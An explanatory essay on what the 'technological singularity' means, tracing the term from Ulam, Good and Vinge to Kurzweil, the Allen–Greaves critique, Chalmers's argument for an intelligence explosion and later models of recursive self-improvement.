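# Definitions of the technological singularity, and whether machines can be called "smarter" than humans on one scale

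## What does "technological singularity" mean, and where does the phrase come from?

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history caused by technology, usually by machines more intelligent than people. Writers disagree about what the turning point is. Some mean the moment when machines start to design better machines. Others mean a date past which nobody can make useful forecasts, a long acceleration of technical change that eventually becomes too fast for people to follow, or the arrival of a mind greater than any human one. Any of these could happen without the others, and refuting one does not refute the rest. When heads of technology companies announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, the claim could be true in one of these senses and false in another.

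Four terms come up in nearly every definition of the singularity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work, though authors set different thresholds. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In an earlier wording from 1997, reprinted in Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012), Bostrom counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains. He left open whether such an intellect would be conscious and whether it would run on a digital computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the work that produces more capable AI, which then does that work better. An intelligence explosion is the series of increasingly capable AIs that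 might follow.

AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, and recursive self-improvement is a process. The process could be slow, or it could stall well short of superintelligence. "Intelligence explosion" means that the process is fast and reaches superintelligence.

### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value or stops behaving smoothly. For example, the function 1/(12 − t), where t is the time of day in hours, equals 1 at eleven in the morning. It equals 10 six minutes before noon and 100 thirty-six seconds before noon, and it passes every number before noon. At noon the formula divides by zero, so it has no value. A quantity that grew this way would become infinite at a known moment.

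Some milder singularities involve nothing infinite. The graph of the absolute value of x is a V, and the corner at the bottom, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1, is a singularity. A quantity that doubles every year has no singularity. It soon becomes enormous, but it is finite on any given date.

In the physics of black holes, a singularity is a point of infinite density. According to general relativity, when a heavy enough star collapses, its matter ends at such a point. The horizon is a surface around the singularity, and not even light can escape from inside it. *Introducing the black hole* (Ruffini and Wheeler, 1971) describes an observer who follows the collapsing matter inward. He would see it crushed to indefinitely high density, and once he had crossed the horizon no force could save him from the same end, while someone who stayed outside would see none of this.

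The borrowed word therefore suggests two things, a quantity that becomes infinite and a boundary that nobody outside can see past. Writers on technology have mostly meant the boundary. In the *Epilogue* to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) wrote that his Singularity reaches no infinite level of computation, memory or anything else. He put the capacity of the whole universe to support intelligence at about 10^90 calculations per second, a vast but finite number. He defended the word by comparing the Singularity to a black hole's horizon, because people today find it hard to see beyond the Singularity, much as they find it hard to see into a black hole.

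People still associate the term with infinity. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg complained that many people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and then ignore the whole subject as unphysical. That is a fair objection to taking a growth curve literally up to the point where it becomes infinite, but not to the claim that machines will outthink people, which doesn't require anything to be infinite.

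### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of a technological singularity is older than the name. Danaylov's collection begins in 1847 with R. Thornton, editor of the *Primitive Expounder*, who had heard of a new mechanical calculator. Thornton wondered whether such machines, once perfected, might think of a way to fix their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding. In 1951, Alan Turing thought that machines able to learn and improve would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places Turing's passage early in a timeline of such arguments.

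The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a leading mathematician and designer of early computers who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

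Ulam recorded the remark in this one sentence, in his own words rather than von Neumann's, and gave no date for the conversation. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science. Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term for a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. On the next page, Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting political events as "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known, which breaks down at singularities. Ulam may therefore have meant that extrapolation would fail, but he did not spell this out, and the phrase may have been only a figure of speech.

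Later writers read more into Ulam's sentence than he wrote. In an online discussion, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), Kurzweil credited von Neumann with foreseeing a point of "almost infinite power". In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) printed the sentence as von Neumann's own and found in it the idea that human progress is exponential. Ulam wrote of acceleration but mentioned neither exponential growth nor infinite power.

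The argument about machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who did not use the word "singularity". Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

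Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught computer science at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He had published a story about artificially increased intelligence in 1966. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said he first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Sandberg credits Vinge's 1993 essay with coining the term, but Vinge had already used it in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black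 hole". As part of his evidence, he wrote that science fiction authors now needed a nuclear war in between to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead.

Vinge recalled in a 2008 interview, transcribed in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), that the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything he said at the 1982 meeting except the word "singularity". Moravec intended to have his own mind improved along with the machines, and the change would look smooth to someone keeping pace with it.

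The fuller statement came in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defined the event by its cause, the creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he gave four ways in which it might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
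- links between people and computers so close that one could fairly call the users superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human brain

Only the first of these is AI in the usual sense, and Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

In the same essay, Vinge looked for forerunners, found Ulam's sentence, and distinguished von Neumann's use of the word from his own. Von Neumann, he wrote, appeared to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. His reading of von Neumann fits Ulam's sentence in the obituary, which names no cause beyond technology and changing ways of life, but it relies on that one secondhand sentence.

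Vinge returned to the comparison in 2001, when he told the magazine *Locus* that he and von Neumann both expected a situation that people could not know in advance, but for different reasons. In 2008 he went further, telling Orban that progress too fast for people to understand probably won't happen unless somebody makes or becomes something smarter than humans. On that view, von Neumann's singularity depends on Vinge's.

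Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience in 2005 and changed its meaning. His Singularity is a future period of technical change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He defined it by the pace and effects of the change, whereas Vinge had emphasized the new kind of mind that would cause it. Kurzweil also expected a different outcome, in which people would merge with their machines until the two were indistinguishable.

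The 2002 chat shows how far apart the two definitions are. Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and then surpass it, but added, "But that's not the Singularity," which he expected around the mid-2040s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, asked from the audience how superintelligent AI could arrive in 2029 and the Singularity not begin until 2040. Kurzweil replied that one machine able to pass the Turing test (to converse so well in writing that a judge takes it for a person) would not immediately tear the fabric of history. That would require many such machines, further exponential growth, and nanotechnology, the building of devices molecule by molecule. On this forecast, Vinge's singularity happens around 2029 and Kurzweil's about fifteen years later.

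### Sorting the meanings

Yudkowsky (2007) divided views of the singularity into three schools and distinguished each school's modest core claim from its strong claim.

Yudkowsky called one school Accelerating Change. Its premise is that advances in technology help produce further advances. Its core claim is that people expect too little change, because they tend to assume the future will bring about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates, and added Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, with a question mark.

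Vinge represents the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on them, making the future different in kind and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after superhuman minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what such a mind would do requires being at least as smart, just as knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing at its level.

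Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges to superintelligence before physical limits stop it. The surge need not follow a smooth curve.

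Yudkowsky held that the three core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the creation of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. The strong Event Horizon claim rules out the forecast, because it amounts to second-guessing a mind greater than the forecaster's. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim makes the forecast wrong, because progress would speed up once faster minds were doing the work. These two strong claims also contradict each other, though he did not spell this out, because saying that a surge will continue until it nears physical limits is itself a prediction about the time after superhuman minds appear.

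The scheme works better for classifying claims than authors. Danaylov objected that Vinge belongs to the Intelligence Explosion school as much as to the Event Horizon school, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports him. In it, Vinge quoted Good with approval and called two different things the essence of the Singularity, "superhumanity" in one passage and an "intellectual runaway" in another.

Yudkowsky also required a school of thought to have premises and conclusions, which a definition alone lacks. He therefore excluded the definition in an old FAQ by the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists. They had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky did not see what would follow if there were such a time.

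Sandberg was less strict. He collected what people had in fact meant by the phrase, and arrived at nine meanings.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and economic growth and social change go with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
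| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vinge |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organization | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
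| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings growing payoffs and growing instability, until a crisis | Sornette, West |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Extropians, Modis |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any |

Only C and D strictly need minds above the human level. A world without a single thinking machine could go through any of the others. Some of the nine also pull in opposite directions. The inflexion point is the moment when acceleration ends, which is close to the reverse of what most people understand by a singularity, and it cannot describe the same curve as infinite progress. Infinite progress is the only entry that takes the mathematical word at face value, and it is the one with almost nobody behind it. (Sandberg allowed a possible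 exception for the physicist Frank Tipler, who connected it with the final collapse of the universe.)

Sandberg thought that three groupings matter most: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These are nearly the same as Yudkowsky's, and Sandberg traced the division back to Bostrom in 1998. But people who use the same grouping can still mean different things. The change might take place in one machine or small group, or across the whole economy. It might happen at the speed of computers, of hardware development, of human life or of history. Some writers care about a single point in time and others about the long trend leading up to it. Sandberg noted that some critics would give up the term altogether because of this confusion.

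In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) define the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, and perhaps even human nature, before the middle of the 21st century. This definition is wide enough to cover most of the list, and they include robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology alongside AI among the technologies that might bring the singularity about. The definition contains no mechanism and no measure of how much change is radical, so it would be hard to show that a singularity in this sense had failed to happen. In the next chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "technological singularity" as another name for "intelligence explosion", a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. A revolution in genetic engineering that remade the human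 body without advanced AI would be a singularity for Eden and colleagues, but not the intelligence explosion that Muehlhauser and Salamon, like Good, have in mind.

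## What did Paul Allen say the singularity was?

Paul Allen co-founded Microsoft and later founded a brain research institute in Seattle. In October 2011, he and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. The title plays on Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In their opening paragraph, reprinted that month in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, they wrote that futurists like Vinge and Kurzweil have argued that the world is close to a tipping point at which "the accelerating pace of smarter and smarter machines will soon outrun all human capabilities". Allen and Greaves said these futurists call this point the singularity because they believe nobody can predict how the human future will unfold after it.

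Allen and Greaves were summarizing a view whose timing they went on to dispute, not offering a definition of their own. They supposed that this kind of singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

### The sentence, claim by claim

Allen and Greaves made five claims in that sentence and a sixth, about unpredictability, in the next. The table compares these claims with Vinge's 1993 essay and Kurzweil's *So what is the singularity?* (2005), a set of questions and answers he wrote to explain his book.

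| Claim | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Machines get smarter | Yes, but three of his four routes involve improving or linking up people | Yes, and people build the new intelligence into their own brains |
| The pace accelerates | Hardware improves steadily, then progress becomes much faster once greater-than-human minds drive it | Growth is exponential throughout, and the power of information technology doubles about every year |
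| Machines overtake people | Yes, and this is the singularity | Yes, but this is "just the precursor" |
| They do so in all capabilities | He speaks of greater-than-human intelligence and lists no abilities | Machines match the "range and subtlety" of human intelligence, then pass it |
| It happens soon | Between 2005 and 2030 | Human-level machines by the end of the 2020s, the singularity in 2045 |
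| Nobody can predict what follows | People must discard their old models | Seeing past it is hard, but people can still reach useful conclusions |

The subject of the sentence is a pace, and a pace can't outrun a capability, so the reader has to guess what it means. It could mean that machines become better than people at everything people do, which is roughly Vinge's singularity, or that change becomes too fast for people to keep up with, which is roughly Kurzweil's. Kurzweil placed the singularity at the point where technical progress is so fast that "non-enhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". Allen and Greaves treated these two events as one, but either could happen alone. Machines might surpass people at every task and then improve only slowly. Or a huge number of machines no cleverer than people, working day and night, might change the world faster than anyone could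 follow.

Kurzweil's word "non-enhanced" also matters, because he expected people to merge with their machines, and those who did would not be left behind. Allen and Greaves treated machines and humans as separate groups. They mentioned Kurzweil's hope that people would copy their brains into superhuman machines, but as something that might happen after the tipping point.

The largest omission from Allen and Greaves's definition is self-improvement. Their tipping point would arrive even if human engineers designed every one of the smarter machines. In Kurzweil's account, machines that have passed human intelligence get access to their own design and improve it in ever shorter cycles, and only this takes the world from the precursor to the singularity. Vinge likewise expected greater-than-human minds to create still more intelligent ones, on "a still-shorter time scale". The AI researcher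 Toby Walsh, also a skeptic, included self-improvement in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, where he defined the singularity by machines that recursively improve themselves and so cause runaway growth.

The phrase "all human capabilities" is closest to Good's "all the intellectual activities" of any person, but it is wider because it also includes plumbing and dancing. "Soon" is a forecast rather than part of the definition, since a singularity in 2300 would still be a singularity. Allen and Greaves accepted this when they allowed that one might happen someday.

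Allen and Greaves described Vinge's view of unpredictability fairly, but not Kurzweil's. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, had already written that seeing past the singularity is "difficult rather than impossible", and that people can use their intelligence to work out something about life after it. Allen and Greaves attributed to him the belief that nobody can even rationally guess what life will be like afterward, but in the same paragraph they reported his guess that people will leave their bodies behind and, in a sense, live forever.

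### The argument against 2045

Allen and Greaves began with Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", his claim that information technologies improve exponentially. They wrote that this is an assertion that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a physical law, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They added that much of the exponential curve comes from assuming an endless supply of more powerful computers. A superhuman machine would need smarter software, they argued, and faster computers would only run today's software faster.

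The rest of their argument depends on the claim that creating such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They wrote that scientists had barely begun to understand those foundations. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of arguments on the subject, they repeated that people can't create the software that could set off the singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

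Reaching that understanding by 2045 would require brain science to speed up massively, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign that it would. Discovery is irregular. Researchers do slow laboratory work, have occasional flashes of insight, and sometimes adopt a new paradigm that makes them reconsider what they thought was settled. Allen and Greaves gave neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself, as one example.

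They also argued that the work gets harder as it goes on, which they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrasted a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job. They concluded that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) printed that line beside Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years' worth of progress in the 21st century.

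In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) objected on October 13 that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had an answer to this in their article, an analogy with bird flight that also appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. A perfect wiring diagram of the brain would be insufficient for the same reason.

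The remaining option was to build an intelligent machine from scratch, but they pointed out that AI was brittle in 2011. A program that played excellent chess couldn't use that skill in any other game. The best programs for medical diagnosis contained a vast amount of detail about the human body, but couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, an assessment first published in 2015 by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, lays the argument out in much this way, with three routes to the software and a reason for doubting each. The group found too little support in Allen and Greaves's article to judge whether progress in brain science and AI was too slow, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed. Allen and Greaves said that progress was slow and that there was far to go, but that doesn't show that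 researchers won't get there by a given date unless somebody measures both how fast the work is going and how much remains.

The complexity brake has the same weakness, as two hypothetical fields show. Suppose that the total work scientists have put into each field doubles every ten years. In the first field, each new layer of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before. Scientists therefore understand one more layer each decade, so progress is steady but never accelerates. In the second field, the layers take one unit of work, then two, then three, and so on. Each layer is still harder than the last, but the number of layers scientists understand doubles about every twenty years, which is exponential growth. Allen and Greaves's argument requires brain science to resemble the first field. They gave reasons to think that the work gets harder, but they did not measure how quickly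 the difficulty grows.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds* (2011), dated October 19. He complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only a 2001 essay of his and seemed not to have read the book whose title they had borrowed. He added, in lines reprinted in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), that he had written the book to answer earlier critics who said that Moore's law would end, that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated.

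Kurzweil compared technology to a gas to explain the law of accelerating returns. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behavior of the whole gas very well. Similarly, he argued, single projects are unpredictable, but the overall price and power of computing follow a regular path. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can derive the behavior of a gas from the statistics of its molecules, whereas Kurzweil had a long record of computing getting cheaper and an explanation for it. His explanation was that when one technology nears its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, the pressure to find a replacement grows. That may well be how it has worked so far, but the pressure doesn't guarantee that a replacement exists.

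His argument from the genome is that it is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long, and each letter is one of four, so each takes two bits to record. That comes to roughly 800 million bytes. Much of the genome is repetitive, and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes Kurzweil's estimate that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so the compressed genome holds about one bit for every 250,000 of them.

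Kurzweil concluded that Allen was wrong to treat every structure and circuit in the brain as unique, and that the brain's design must consist largely of repeating patterns, including about a billion pattern-recognizing units in the cortex. He had explained earlier, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, that the wiring starts out partly random and organizes itself as a person encounters the world.

This rules out a separate genetic instruction for every circuit, but it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand. A short set of instructions can be very hard to discover, and the byte count leaves out the living cell and growing embryo that the genome needs to produce a brain. As Skepticblog pointed out, Kurzweil himself agreed in 2010 with his critic, the biologist P. Z. Myers, that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain by studying the genome. Kurzweil also granted that learning adds a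 great deal of information to the brain, but replied that AI systems can learn too.

Finally, Kurzweil protested that he had never proposed to simulate a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. He wanted researchers to find out how the different types of neurons and the larger modules work, and then borrow the methods for AI. He added in passing that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions", which turned out to be the strongest point in his reply.

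### Software without the science

Kurzweil and Allen agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Both expected human-level AI to depend heavily on brain science, but they disagreed about how fast that science would advance. In 2005, Kurzweil called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and the following year he described reverse-engineering the brain as something like an "existence proof" that the software would come. He thought that understanding the brain would be enough to produce human-level AI, while Allen and Greaves thought such understanding was necessary.

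AI developed by another route, one that didn't require a theory of how people think. To make a large language model, engineers choose a general type of neural network and a training procedure. The training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until it is good at predicting the next piece of a text, and later training rewards helpful answers and correct solutions. Researchers don't fully understand how the finished models work either, and a field called interpretability tries to find out. Vinge came closer to predicting this in 1993, when he expected "lots of false starts and experimentation" and imagined researchers being taken by surprise while "just tweaking some parameters".

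The models also pass Allen and Greaves's test, since any widely used chatbot can infer that a tightrope walker has good balance. One commenter in a 2011 forum discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, guessed that by the time AI could do this, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Another thought that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, and language models have shown that view to be correct.

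Some of the premise is defensible. Artificial neural networks began as a crude imitation of neurons, so brain science contributed something. But the borrowed idea dates from the 1940s and is nothing like the deep understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. The models also learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they pick up much of what human thinking produces without anyone having to explain how people produce it.

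Allen and Greaves gave a general reason why software could not get far ahead of the science of cognition, and it has since got very far ahead. A defender could still say that they were talking about software that could set off the singularity, and that language models are not yet that. The missing abilities may require a science of cognition. An essay in Fast Company Middle East predicts that designs based on the brain will replace deep learning, the technique behind today's models, though its author admits that few people share this view.

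The history of these models also blurs Allen and Greaves's distinction between hardware and software. They were right that no program from 2011 would turn into a modern chatbot if it ran faster. But they thought of software as something people write once they understand what it has to do. In machine learning, people write a fairly short training program, and the computer then does an immense calculation to find the numbers that make the model work. More hardware can therefore make software better as well as faster. The result resembles Kurzweil's picture of the genome, a compact design that grows into something far more complicated through learning, although engineers didn't arrive at it by studying the genome or the brain.

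Allen and Greaves's claims about brain science itself have held up better. The mid-2020s have passed without an effective model of the whole human brain, so they were right to doubt Kurzweil's schedule on that point. Their warning about extending trends is also sound. Their conclusion about 2045 may still prove true, but their main argument no longer supports it, because the slow progress of brain science did not hold AI back.

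The complexity brake can be extended beyond brain science to any research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, which could include AI research even when AI does it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes that case. AI systems may work faster than human scientists and still face diminishing returns, and if even one essential component, such as computation or storage, is hard to improve, it can hold back the rest. Allen and Greaves applied the brake to people trying to build the first superhuman machine, whereas Thorstad's version applies to that machine's own attempts to build a better one.

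## Is the singularity a machine that improves itself?

Allen and Greaves left self-improvement out of their sentence, but many writers consider it the whole idea of the singularity. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called the intelligence explosion the core sense of the word "singularity", whether or not anything becomes infinite.

Self-improvement alone is a much weaker idea than an intelligence explosion. In a 2026 research note from the AI evaluation group METR, two researchers observed that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for AI that improves without human help, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Computing met the loosest of these standards decades ago, because engineers have long used computers to design better chips. Most of the argument is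 about whether AI will provide the stronger kind of self-improvement that an intelligence explosion needs.

### Good's argument

Good made his 1965 argument in three sentences, which come to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
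4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs another assumption. A machine that can design better machines than people can might still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers closed this gap by supposing that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Since that machine can design something better than anything people can design, and people designed it, it can design something better than itself.

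That covers only one generation. For an explosion, the same thing has to happen repeatedly, the gains must not shrink to nothing, and the machines have to actually do the designing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) identify Good's "unquestionably" as the mistake. In their models, an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if a missing input holds up the loop.

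Good (1962) gave an earlier version of the argument just as confidently, starting from a less powerful machine. He imagined that engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the cost, one that matched a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build one that matched or surpassed a baby Newton. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that an explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow.

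### From AI to AI++

Chalmers set out the missing steps. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
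- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He thought a lack of motivation or active prevention was most likely to stop an intelligence explosion.

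For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method until it yields geniuses. Copying a brain has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. With a learning program, though, engineers can improve the program and train it for longer. AI has developed this way, which supports his argument.

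The third premise, the explosion itself, depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis. This is the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could design. Such percentages are meaningful only if intelligence has a scale. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence, which takes 49 steps of 10% if superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence.

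### Why a loop need not explode

Chalmers combined this argument with one that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985 about machines that design faster machines. Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The successor does the same work in one year, the next machine in six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so an unlimited number of redesigns fits into four years.

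How much intelligence grows in those four years depends on the size of the gains. The table compares a loop in which every redesign adds 10% with one in which the gains also halve, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on.

| Redesigns completed | Years elapsed | Intelligence if every gain is 10% | Intelligence if the gains halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
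| 10 | 3.996 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 100 | just under 4 | 13,781 | 1.21 |

In the last column, intelligence never reaches 1.22 times its starting level. Both machines improve themselves endlessly and at an increasing pace, but only one undergoes an intelligence explosion. Self-improvement therefore leads to a singularity only if the gains stay large enough.

The exploding column also has a problem, because its redesigns have to keep getting faster. After ten redesigns, with about a day and a half left, the machine is only 2.6 times as intelligent as when it started. Nearly all the growth comes in the remaining hours, and the thirtieth redesign would have to take about a tenth of a second. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of self-improvement the generation time. He shows that ability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation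 time rapidly approaches zero, however large the gains are.

Real generation times are far from zero, since training a leading model can take three months or more. But an explosion doesn't require infinite growth. If each generation took three months and doubled the ability of the last, ability would grow about a thousandfold in two and a half years.

### What the definition leaves open

Good wrote about a single machine, but the loop could also run through thousands of AIs in one company or through many companies at once. Yudkowsky later treated it as an open question whether the explosion would be local or distributed. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes a loop that starts inside AI companies and then speeds up other technologies and the production of ordinary goods.

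Writers also disagree about how fast and how far the process must go. Chalmers allowed decades for each of his last two steps, though he noted that some people would expect the final one within days. He later defined the singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) requires only that AI compress years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which no physical process will do. A burst of progress that stopped short of superintelligence could therefore be an intelligence explosion for Chan and colleagues but not for Chalmers or for Cunningham and colleagues.

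Another question is which parts of AI development the self-improvement loop must include. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, distinguishes an explosion in software alone from two that also involve hardware. It measures the room for growth in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the software uses it.

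| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Main delay in the newest part of the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Added room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other software | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | 10^13-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to put new technology into factories and make enough chips | About 75% | A further 10^6-fold |
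| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and the number of chips, with robots building the factories | Years to build a factory | About 90% | A further 10^5-fold on Earth |

The percentages are the authors' judgments and exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. The slowest type is the most likely to accelerate because it relies least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as raw materials last. But the name fits that case badly, since a robot economy could keep doubling without its machines becoming more intelligent.

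Showing that software improvements alone are too weak would not refute the idea, because the other two types would still be possible. They would be slower to start and would involve more countries and companies.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He doubts the claim that growth will then accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds Chalmers's evidence thin.

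Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference between them is fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers. Both criticisms are right, and they leave the thesis with very little support in Chalmers's paper.

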